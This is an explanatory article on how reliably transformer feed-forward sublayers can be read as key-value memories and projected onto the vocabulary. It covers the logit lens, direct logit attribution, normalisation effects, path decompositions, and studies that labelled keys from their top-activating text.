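# How reliable is it to treat transformer feed-forward layers as memories and read their vectors as words?

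## What a feed-forward sublayer computes and how its vectors are read as words

Today's large language models are built on the transformer, a neural-network design that repeats two kinds of processing step. One of these, the feed-forward sublayer, holds about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed treating such a sublayer as a memory that stores vectors and adds some of them to the model's working state when the text so far matches some pattern. They also turned each stored vector into a ranked list of words, using the same matrix that the model uses to turn its last internal state into a prediction.

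Some of these lists look meaningful. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) report in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that one vector in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, gives "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". Whether the vector stores something about food and drink, and whether the model uses it to talk about them, depends on what the model does with the vector, which in turn depends on some details of the architecture.

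### From tokens to logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). It turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each made of an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. The attention sublayer moves information between positions by adding to each position's vector a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones. The weights depend on the text. The feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately.

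Neither kind of sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the resulting running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and position is a hidden state. Unrolled from the start, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{FF}_k\right),$$

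where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token and the other terms are the sublayers' outputs at that position.

After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the output embedding $W_U$, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. The result is one score per token, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Most open-weight models released since 2023 normalise with RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026). RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square. (GPT-2 has the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean.) RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, but one can absorb that scale into the matrix that follows, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) does. So

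$$\text{logits} = \frac{h_L}{\sigma(h_L)}\,W_U, \qquad \sigma(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

A token's logit is therefore a dot product between the normalised hidden state and that token's column of $W_U$. It is large when the two vectors point the same way.

### The sublayer as a weighted sum

In its original form, with bias terms left out, the feed-forward sublayer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V.$$

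Here $x$ is the hidden state that enters the sublayer (in most models after a normalisation of its own), $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices with $d_m$ rows of length $d$, and $f$ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Written row by row, the same formula is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x\cdot k_i).$$

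The model takes the dot product of $x$ with row $k_i$ of $K$, applies $f$ to get a coefficient $m_i$, multiplies row $v_i$ of $V$ by it, and adds up the results. Geva and colleagues call $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value, terms they take from earlier neural memory networks with a nearly identical formula. One key with its value vector makes a memory cell, which is the same thing as one feed-forward neuron. (Attention has keys and values too, and they are unrelated to these.)

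In the model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020, each feed-forward layer typically adds a blend of hundreds of value vectors to the residual stream. The model has 16 layers with 4,096 cells each, 65,536 in all, and a typical input gives a non-zero coefficient to between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer.

Most current models use a gated version of the sublayer, which Shazeer (2020) introduced in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. It has three weight matrices. In the variant called SwiGLU, the coefficient of neuron $i$ is a product of two dot products, one of which first passes through a smooth relative of ReLU:

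$$m_i = \mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot k_i), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The neuron now has a gate vector $g_i$ and an input vector $k_i$, which together act as the key, and an output vector $v_i$ as before. To keep the parameter count equal, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. The log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, still fell from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma uses a close variant.

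The gated sublayer is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors, so one can still project its output vectors onto the vocabulary. But its weights can be negative, unlike those of a ReLU sublayer. When $x\cdot g_i$ is large and positive and $x\cdot k_i$ is large and negative, the SwiGLU coefficient is strongly negative and the model subtracts the output vector, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They also note that flipping the signs of both $k_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the neuron's computation unchanged. Because that flip reverses the neuron's word list, which end counts as the top is an accident of training for a gated neuron, and a reading that quotes only the top tokens can miss half of what the neuron does.

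### Three kinds of vector, one matrix

Vocabulary projection means multiplying a vector of length $d$ by $W_U$ and sorting the tokens by score. Any such vector will produce a list. Researchers apply it to hidden states, to the outputs of components on a particular input, and to fixed weights, and the lists mean different things in each case.

Projecting a hidden state onto the vocabulary is called the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2 applies its output embedding only after the last layer, but nostalgebraist also applied it after earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The intermediate guesses often made sense. For example, when a passage broke off at "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" at an intermediate layer and became "oregressive" in later layers. The post also warned that activations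 probably hold information that no ranking of tokens would reveal.

Projecting a component's output on one input is direct logit attribution. It rests on the residual stream being a sum. Run the model on a prompt, note the value of $\sigma(h_L)$, and hold it fixed. The logit of a token $y$, whose column in $W_U$ is $u_y$, then splits exactly into one term per component:

$$\text{logit}_y = \frac{1}{\sigma(h_L)}\left(h_0\cdot u_y + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \mathrm{Attn}_k\cdot u_y + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \mathrm{FF}_k\cdot u_y\right).$$

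McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use this calculation to score every sublayer of a 7-billion-parameter model. They first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A feed-forward term can be split further into one term $m_i\,v_i\cdot u_y$ per memory cell, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits the attention terms by the earlier position the information came from. The terminology varies. McGrath and colleagues call their calculation the logit lens, while *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats direct logit attribution as a generalisation of the logit lens.

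Projecting a fixed weight vector such as $v_i$ requires no prompt. In the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues split a value vector's effect on a token into a static score, $v_i\cdot u_y$, which is the same for every input, and a coefficient, $m_i$, which changes with the input but is the same for every token. A positive coefficient scales all the scores by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. A single ranked list can therefore represent the vector across all inputs on which its coefficient is positive, but the list doesn't show which inputs those are or how large the coefficient gets.

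### A projection by hand

A small example model has two dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens. The columns of $W_U$ are (2, 0) for "tea", (0, 2) for "Paris" and (2, 2) for "café". The model's last feed-forward sublayer has two memory cells and uses ReLU. The keys are $k_1 = (1, -1)$ and $k_2 = (1, 0)$, and the value vectors are $v_1 = (2, -1)$ and $v_2 = (-3, 5)$.

The input hidden state $x = (1, -1)$ has a root mean square of 1, so normalising it changes nothing. The coefficients are $m_1 = 1 + 1 = 2$ and $m_2 = 1$, and the sublayer's output is $2(2, -1) + (-3, 5) = (1, 3)$. Adding this to $x$ gives a final hidden state of $(2, 2)$. Its root mean square is 2, so normalising it gives $(1, 1)$, which the model multiplies by $W_U$. "Café" has a logit of 4 and each of the others has a logit of 2, so the probability of "café" is about 79%.

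| Vector projected | tea | Paris | café | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state before the sublayer, (1, −1) | 2 | −2 | 0 | tea |
| Value vector 1, (2, −1) | 4 | −2 | 2 | tea |
| Value vector 2, (−3, 5) | −6 | 10 | 4 | Paris |
| Sublayer output divided by 2, (0.5, 1.5) | 1 | 3 | 4 | café |
| Final hidden state divided by 2, (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | café |

The first row is a logit lens reading, the next two are word lists for fixed weights, and the fourth is a direct logit attribution. The attributions add up. The final normalisation divides everything by 2, so the first row becomes 1, −1 and 0, and adding the fourth row to this gives the last row.

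Each value vector gives "café" a moderate score, and their scores for "tea" and "Paris" partly cancel, so together they predict "café" even though neither ranks it first. Something similar is common in real models. Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 text prefixes through their 16-layer model and found that, in every layer, the top token of the sublayer's whole output matched none of its value vectors' top tokens in at least 68% of cases.

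### What a word list is taken to show

A researcher who quotes such a list may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is about the vector's direct effect, which is how it changes the logits by passing along the residual stream to the output unchanged. McGrath and colleagues distinguish this from the indirect effect, which passes through later layers, and from the total effect, which includes every path. In the example above, the sublayer was the last one, so only the final normalisation came between its output and the logits. If the same sublayer were in layer 5 of a 48-layer model, the vector (1, 3) would become part of the input to 43 more layers. Those layers might amplify it, cancel it, or turn it into a vector that reads as quite different words, but the projection of (1, 3) would be the same in every case.

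A stronger claim is that the list describes the component's total effect on the model's behaviour. Projection alone cannot establish this. Testing it requires an experiment on the running model, such as ablation (removing the component's output) or activation patching (replacing an activation with the one from a different prompt), to see how the prediction changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard illustration of patching, which inserts a hidden state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a run on a prompt about the Colosseum and checks whether the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

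People who use word lists to explain or audit a model usually need this stronger claim. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) extract directions from a neuron's weights. They give a language model the top 50 tokens of those directions, along with text that activates the neuron, and have it describe what the neuron does. Geva and colleagues picked ten of GPT-2's value vectors by what they promote, raised their coefficients, and cut the toxicity of the generated text by almost half. This is some evidence that those ten vectors' word lists described a real contribution.

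Other readings have no such check. Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students, one of whom looked for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers of Llama-3.1-8B ranked "steward" highly before the final layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The lens cannot show whether "steward" played any part in producing the answer, even though the ranking looks like a stereotype that later layers removed. The student was unsure what firm conclusions to draw.

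The most ambitious claim, the memory view proper, is that the list describes what the sublayer has stored. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the input and that its value vector represents the tokens likely to follow. Knowledge editing often relies on a claim of this kind, since an editor who wants to change a fact by changing a few weights has to know which weights hold it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes knowledge editing among the safety applications of interpretability.

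A component can make a word more likely without storing the fact behind it. Suppose earlier layers have already used the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to write a "Paris" direction into the residual stream. A later neuron may detect that direction and add more of it, a pattern Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. "Paris" would be at the top of the neuron's word list, and removing the neuron might well lower the probability of the right answer. But the link between the tower and the city would be stored elsewhere, and rewriting this neuron's value vector would not change that link.

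## What the mathematics guarantees and what it leaves out

Geva and colleagues compare the feed-forward sublayer to a network that has a memory in a fairly literal sense. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built that network to answer questions about short stories, such as where the apple is after Sam picks it up, walks into the bedroom and drops it. The network stores each sentence in a memory slot as a pair of vectors. It turns the question into a vector, takes its dot product with the first vector in each pair, and applies softmax to the results to get positive weights that add up to 1. It then adds up the second vectors, each multiplied by its pair's weight, and uses the sum to predict the answer.

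If $x$ is the question vector and the pairs are the rows of $K$ and $V$, this memory and the feed-forward sublayer look like this:

$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(xK^\top)\,V, \qquad \mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V.$$

The only difference, as Geva and colleagues point out, is that the feed-forward sublayer has no normalising function. Softmax exponentiates each dot product and then divides by the total, and ReLU does neither. Suppose a memory has two cells whose dot products with the input are 2 and 1. Softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and ReLU gives them 2 and 1. If the dot products are −1 and −3, softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12, but ReLU gives zero for both. So a softmax memory always returns a blend of its value vectors, even when no key matches the query well, whereas a ReLU sublayer can return nothing, or a sum much longer than any of its value vectors.

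The equations don't show where the contents come from. In the story network, you can find out what a slot holds by looking up the sentence that the network put there. A feed-forward sublayer writes nothing into its cells while the model runs, because training has already set $K$ and $V$. After describing the resemblance, Geva and colleagues ask what memories the layers store and use experiments to find out.

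### Why the formula is no evidence of memory

For any row vector $h$ and matrix $V$, the product $hV$ equals $\sum_i h_i v_i$ by the definition of matrix multiplication, where $v_i$ is row $i$ of $V$. Any network that has two weight matrices with a simple function between them can therefore be written in key-value form, including a classifier of handwritten digits and an untrained transformer with random weights. If that transformer has the same dimensions as the model of Geva and colleagues, it also has 4,096 keys and 4,096 value vectors in each layer.

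There is more than one way to write a layer as a memory, too. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, start from how gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a weight matrix $W$. Each training input $x_t$ to the layer adds a small matrix built from $x_t$ and an error signal $e_t$, which is a vector pointing in the direction that would have reduced the error. If $W_0$ is the random matrix at the start and there are $T$ training inputs, then the trained layer computes

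$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t\cdot x)\,e_t.$$

This is also a key-value memory, but its keys are the training inputs and its values are the error signals. This description is exact for any linear layer trained this way, including each matrix in a feed-forward sublayer. The memory has one cell for every training input instead of one for every neuron, so it is empty before training starts, while the neuron-based memory of Geva and colleagues already has all its cells.

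Irie and colleagues note that such rewritings are not unique, and the algebra doesn't favour any one of them as the true account of what a layer remembers. But ReLU gives a reason to prefer the neuron-based version. In a purely linear layer, one could blend the keys with one another, undo the blending in the value vectors, and get the same output from a different set of cells. In a feed-forward sublayer, this changes the result because ReLU acts on each coefficient separately. Neurons are therefore real units of the computation, though this doesn't show that they are also units of storage.

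A similar doubt has come up about attention, which also has the form of a memory. *Universal Hopfield Networks* (2022), a study of associative memories (systems that recall a stored pattern from a cue), includes experiments with a modified transformer. Based on these, it suggests that the learned key and query matrices may not correspond to memories at all, and that transformers may work well simply because the multiplications in their update rule are useful.

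The memory view therefore has content only if it includes a claim about what training does to the weights. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes that attention heads pass on information about which sequence the model is processing, and that the feed-forward layers organise themselves during training to identify the sequence and then retrieve the next token. Unlike the formula, this proposal could be false. Attention may instead do more of the storing. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, still lists storage in feed-forward layers and storage in attention as competing hypotheses.

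### How well such a memory would retrieve

If a feed-forward sublayer does store associations, how cleanly would it recall them? In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) work this out for a memory of $N$ random key-value pairs, where the query exactly matches one stored key. The output is a scaled copy of the right value vector plus a mixture of all the wrong ones. They measure the average squared length of the wrong part relative to the right part.

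For ReLU the calculation is short. The dot product of a random key of dimension $d$ with itself is about $d$, so the right value vector contributes a squared length proportional to $d^2$. The dot product with a different random key averages zero and has an average square of $d$. ReLU removes the negative half of these, which leaves $d/2$ for each wrong key, or $Nd/2$ altogether. The noise-to-signal ratio is

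$$\frac{Nd/2}{d^2} = \frac{N}{2d}.$$

Without ReLU, the ratio of noise to signal would be $N/d$. With the exponential function that softmax uses, and the scaling that is standard in attention, it is roughly $N/e^{2(\sqrt d-1)}$. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, $N$ is 4,096 and $d$ is 1,024. The ratio is then 2 for ReLU, so the wrong values would outweigh the right one, and about $5 \times 10^{-24}$ for the exponential. Dividing by the total doesn't change the ratio, because it shrinks signal and noise equally. So the important difference between the story network's memory and a feed-forward sublayer, at least for clean recall, is the exponential. Zhong and colleagues regard normalisation mainly as an aid to stable training.

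With random keys, about half the cells would be active on any input. Trained keys aren't random, and the share in the trained model is usually lower. But the calculation shows that calling a ReLU sublayer a key-value memory gives no reason to expect it to return one value at a time. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) similarly distinguishes how much a memory can store from how accurately it can select what it needs.

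Zhong and colleagues suggest why ReLU works. An imprecise memory may be pushed to store several unrelated facts under overlapping keys, which would let it fit more into a fixed number of cells. They cite an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic replaced ReLU with a function closer to the exponential. Individual neurons became easier to interpret, but the model got worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. This evidence is only suggestive, and they describe their paper as closer to a blog post than to formal research. If they are right, though, word lists are less informative, because a cell that serves several unrelated facts has no single topic for its list to reveal.

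### What projection gets exactly right

Vocabulary projection has a stronger mathematical basis than the memory view. Because a dot product is linear, direct logit attribution is exact for a fixed scale $\sigma(h_L)$ of the final normalisation. A component that adds $c$ to the residual stream makes a direct contribution of $c\cdot u_y/\sigma(h_L)$ to the logit of token $y$, and other components' outputs affect this contribution only by changing the scale.

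But people often take a component's effect to be what would change if the component were absent. Removing $c$ from the final hidden state also changes the scale, and that changes the contribution of everything else. Write $r$ for the final hidden state and $u$ for the token's column of the output embedding. Then the change in the logit is

$$\frac{r\cdot u}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{(r-c)\cdot u}{\sigma(r-c)} = \frac{c\cdot u}{\sigma(r)} + (r-c)\cdot u\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right).$$

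The first term on the right is the direct logit attribution. The second is the rescaling of all the other contributions, and the attribution leaves it out.

This can matter, as in the example with tea, Paris and café, where the sublayer added (1, 3) to a hidden state of (1, −1). The addition raised the root mean square from 1 to 2, which halved the earlier hidden state's contribution.

| Token | Attribution with the scale fixed | Change in logit if the sublayer's output is removed and the scale recomputed |
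|---|---|---|
| tea | 1 | 0 |
| Paris | 3 | 4 |
| café | 4 | 4 |

By attribution the sublayer favours "café" over "Paris". By removal it favours them equally and does nothing for "tea".

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the same gap in GPT-2 Small. They computed both quantities for every attention head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. Both are called direct effects, but on average they differed by 49% of the size of the removal effect. They also made a version of the model that divides by a constant instead of the actual scale, replacing the normalisation steps one at a time and fine-tuning along the way. In that version the difference was exactly zero, as the formula predicts. The 49% figure is for attention heads, and the difference might be larger or smaller for a feed-forward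 sublayer or a single neuron.

A neuron can even act mainly through the scale. Baroni and colleagues looked at three neurons in the last feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 Medium whose long value vectors shift all logits by about the same amount. Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, so these neurons seem to do next to nothing when judged by projection. But a long vector raises $\sigma(h_L)$, which shrinks the differences between all the logits and makes the model less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, the original model's predictions got worse, but those of the version with a constant scale did not change.

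### Gains, constants and signs

A smaller example illustrates the other omissions. Two tokens, A and B, have columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the output embedding, and the value vector is $v = (2, 1)$. Ignoring normalisation for now, the direct reading gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, so A ranks first.

Suppose that the final normalisation has learned gains of 1 and 3 for the two coordinates. Multiplying $v$ by these gains gives (2, 3), and B now ranks first. One can easily avoid this mistake by folding the gains into the output embedding before projecting. LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean can be folded in too. Only the division by the scale cannot, because it depends on the input.

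Some models, among them Google's Gemma 2, also normalise the output of the feed-forward sublayer before adding it to the residual stream. If $y = \sum_i m_i v_i$ is the sublayer's raw output and $\gamma$ holds the gains of this extra step, value vector $i$ reaches the residual stream as

$$\frac{m_i}{\sigma(y)}\,(\gamma\odot v_i),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. A correct word list for such a model has to include $\gamma$. The size of each neuron's contribution also depends on every other active neuron in the sublayer, through $\sigma(y)$, so a large coefficient no longer guarantees a large contribution.

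Bias terms are another loose end. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which compares neurons with the features that an added network learns, writes the sublayer out in full as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i + b_i)\,v_i + b_V.$$

The sublayer adds the vector $b_V$ on every input. This vector has no key, and the value vectors' word lists do not account for it.

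Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token with a positive score can still become less likely. In the example, $v$ gives B a positive score, but if both logits start at zero, adding $v$ lowers B's probability from 50% to 27%. Whether a token appears to be promoted or suppressed depends on the baseline, and practice varies. McGrath and colleagues subtract the average over the vocabulary. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, subtract the second-highest score. If a vector gives three tokens scores of 4, 3 and −1, the first method shows two promoted tokens and the second shows one. Both methods rank the tokens in the same order.

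A negative coefficient reverses the order. Geva and colleagues are right that the ranking doesn't depend on the coefficient for ReLU, whose coefficients are never negative. But GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that goes slightly below zero for negative inputs, reaching a minimum of about −0.17. At that coefficient the sublayer adds (−0.34, −0.17), which puts B ahead of A. Each such reversal is weak because GELU coefficients can't go lower, but many could add up.

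In gated models, the coefficient has no lower bound. Zhong and colleagues fit SwiGLU into their memory framework by treating one factor of the coefficient as the match with the key and the other as a gate that amplifies or suppresses the response. But when the coefficient is negative, the sublayer subtracts the value it has retrieved, which is odd for a memory. Only measurement can show how many neurons behave this way.

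### When a later layer reads the vector

So far $v$ has gone straight to the output. Suppose instead that a later layer reads it and adds $Mv$ to the residual stream, where

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Mv = \begin{pmatrix} -2\\ 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v + Mv = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

This layer removes whatever is in the first coordinate and adds the same amount to the second, so A ends up with 0 and B with 3. The direct reading gave A 2 and B 1. That correctly describes the direct effect of $v$, but it is wrong about what the model does with $v$, because B ends up ahead of A.

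This can't be detected from $v$ alone. It requires knowing $M$, which isn't a fixed matrix in a real transformer. A later layer's response to a vector depends on the rest of the hidden state, and attention layers also respond to other positions in the text. The same value vector might have a total effect of (2, 1) on one prompt and (0, 3) on the next, in which case no single word list could describe its total effect. One could average the later layers' response over many prompts, as the Jacobian lens does, but the average will be wrong for some of them. Only experiments can show how common the problem is in practice, and ablation experiments have found later layers erasing what earlier ones wrote.

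### Splitting a network into paths

The example has two routes from $v$ to the output, one direct and one through $M$. If every later layer were a fixed matrix, and there were $n$ of them, the total effect would be

$$(I+M_n)\cdots(I+M_2)(I+M_1)\,v,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Multiplying out the brackets gives $2^n$ terms, one for each choice of which layers to pass through and which to skip. The direct reading is the single term that skips them all. For a value vector in layer 5 of a 48-layer model, it is one term out of about 8.8 trillion. It could still be the largest by far, since the number of paths says nothing about their size.

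Real layers are non-linear, so the response to a sum of vectors isn't the sum of the responses. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* with a method called Jet Expansions. A jet is a truncated Taylor series, which describes a function near a base point using its value and first $k$ derivatives there. When a layer receives a sum of vectors, the method takes a jet of the layer at each vector and forms a weighted average of the jets, so that each term belongs to one incoming vector. Repeating this layer by layer produces a set of explicit paths from input to output. The remainder is whatever the paths don't reproduce, so the paths and remainder always add up to the model's output.

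Chen and colleagues show that for ReLU the remainder can be zero with first derivatives alone, if the weights can depend on the input. Suppose one component contributes an input of 3 and another −1. ReLU of their sum is 2, and the expansion around 3 also gives 3 − 1 = 2, so all the weight can go to the first component. With inputs of 1 and −3, ReLU gives 0, and the weight has to go to the second. So even when the split is exact, how much travels along a component's path depends on what the other components have written.

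The logit lens is the crudest member of this family. It expands the final normalisation and output embedding around an intermediate hidden state and drops all the derivatives, so everything that later layers add is left in the remainder. Chen and colleagues find that keeping the first derivative gives more meaningful readings for GPT-Neo 2.7B, a model on which the plain logit lens works badly. It also gives logits closer to the model's own, but this is less impressive because the first-derivative version also takes the final hidden state as an input.

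The method can produce readings without a prompt. Chen and colleagues select short paths, run the whole vocabulary through them, and record which word pairs each path favours. In OLMo-7B, an open model, the path through the third feed-forward sublayer favours adding "-ing" to the current token, and the path through the ninth favours "'t". Removing the third sublayer lowered the logit for "-ing" by 0.58, and removing the ninth lowered the logit for "'t" by 9.73. Both logits fell, as the readings suggested, but the effect was weak for the third sublayer and strong for the ninth.

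Chen and colleagues also compare Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which Meta trained to avoid toxic text. The chat version's score on a standard toxicity test dropped from 21.25 to 0, while the total weight of toxic word pairs in the short paths barely changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. They conclude that the training hid the toxic associations without erasing them. The word pairs alone don't establish this, because the training might have changed longer paths that this total leaves out. The models' responses to prompts designed to provoke them are better evidence. On the hardest of these prompts, Llama-2-7B gave toxic output 88% of the time and the chat version 84%.

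Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the expansions are not unique, and that the size of the remainder depends on the weights and number of derivatives the user chooses. Adding derivatives doesn't necessarily shrink it. Jet Expansions are therefore a good way to see what a projection leaves out, but a path that the method can isolate isn't necessarily important.

### Reading a side effect

Huang and colleagues translate small transformers into programs in a variant of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and then delete every part of the program that the model's answers don't depend on. The remaining program shows the routes through which each component affects those answers. If a feed-forward sublayer remains only because a later attention head passes its output on, the right way to read the sublayer is to multiply its output by that head's weights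 and then by the output embedding.

Anyone who applies the output embedding directly is reading a side effect, and Huang and colleagues call the resulting interpretation "illusory". In the two-token example, suppose $M$ belongs to an attention head that carries $v$ from an early word to the end of the sentence. The prediction at the end then receives only $Mv = (-2, 2)$, which favours B. The direct reading of $v$ favours A, but it concerns the token right after the early word, which may not be the prediction of interest. Huang and colleagues add that many components work by influencing which positions attention heads attend to. The words read from such a component's output may be irrelevant to what it does.

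They complain that many studies project components onto the vocabulary anyway, and defend the result only by its plausibility. The logic of this complaint is hard to fault, because a list can look sensible and accurately describe a route that the model hardly uses. It is less clear how often that happens in large language models. Huang and colleagues worked with small models trained on tasks such as copying and matching brackets, and they obtained short programs mainly from models that could also handle inputs longer than those in training. The method also relies on replacing each normalisation with a linear step, as Baroni and colleagues did.

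Tracing the route also has a limit. If a head along the way blends vectors from several positions and another feed-forward sublayer then processes the blend, we can't recover what each vector would have contributed, because the sublayer's output for the blend isn't the same as blending its outputs for each vector. Huang and colleagues' software gives a warning when this happens.

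## What people found when they labelled keys and values

The key-value formula fits any network of this shape, so the conjecture that keys capture patterns and value vectors represent likely next tokens needs evidence from trained weights. Geva and colleagues looked for this evidence in a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. People labelled the text that activated the keys, and a program compared the value vectors' top tokens with the words that followed that text.

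### The text that activates a key

Geva and colleagues picked ten keys at random from each layer, for a total of 160 out of 65,536. For each key, they ran every prefix of every sentence in the training set through the model and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. (The sentence "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) A graduate student in natural language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes, described them, and marked each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

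The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fit some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where one key responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 up. The top prefixes of one key in layer 16 were all about television shows but had no obvious wording in common.

The paper's appendix prints all 25 prefixes for a key in layer 5. 21 of them end in "press", and the student labelled the key accordingly. But some of the prefixes are about pressing a button in a video game, others about journalists, and one about a wrestling move, so the key seems to detect the word regardless of its meaning. A second label, for press and news, covers only four prefixes. Three prefixes have no label, and two of those end in "switched", which may be another pattern, too rare to count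 under the rule of three.

Geva and colleagues also checked the split between shallow and semantic keys without using human judgement. For 1,600 keys, they deleted the first, the last or a random token from each key's top 50 prefixes. Deleting the last token changed the coefficient most, as expected of keys that detect final words, but had less effect in the upper layers. This supports the general trend across layers but doesn't confirm the label of any particular key.

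### What top activations hide

A typical input activates at least a tenth of the cells in a layer, so the average cell is active on at least 10 million of the training prefixes. Its label describes 25 of them, and the labelling doesn't show what the cell does on the rest.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how misleading such a small sample can be. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each set suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings are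 unrelated.

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the ten had been chosen. For some sets, the researchers ranked sentences using random directions (arbitrary vectors) instead of neurons.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 80% | 8% |
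| Highest scores along a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 14% | 38% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's hidden states. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region, so the far end of almost any direction is likely to contain a cluster of similar sentences. Some unusual sentences also rank highly for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out such outliers.

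The BERT result doesn't transfer directly to feed-forward keys, because a "neuron" in that study is one coordinate of the final hidden state. But Geva and colleagues used nearly the same procedure, ranking texts by the dot product of a hidden state with a fixed vector, the key. They argued, reasonably, that three matching prefixes would be unlikely if the sentences were drawn at random, but the BERT results suggest that random vectors are a better comparison than random sentences. Labelling 160 trained keys doesn't show how many patterns the students would have found if random vectors had replaced them.

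One defence of the labels is that the 16-layer model learned only from Wikipedia and Geva and colleagues searched its entire training set, so there is no obvious second dataset on which the labels should also hold. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers another, suggesting that neurons that promote one particular next token may behave more consistently than neurons in general. The top prompts in that study came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but the paper accepts that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Neither defence addresses the finding that random directions also produced patterns within a single dataset.

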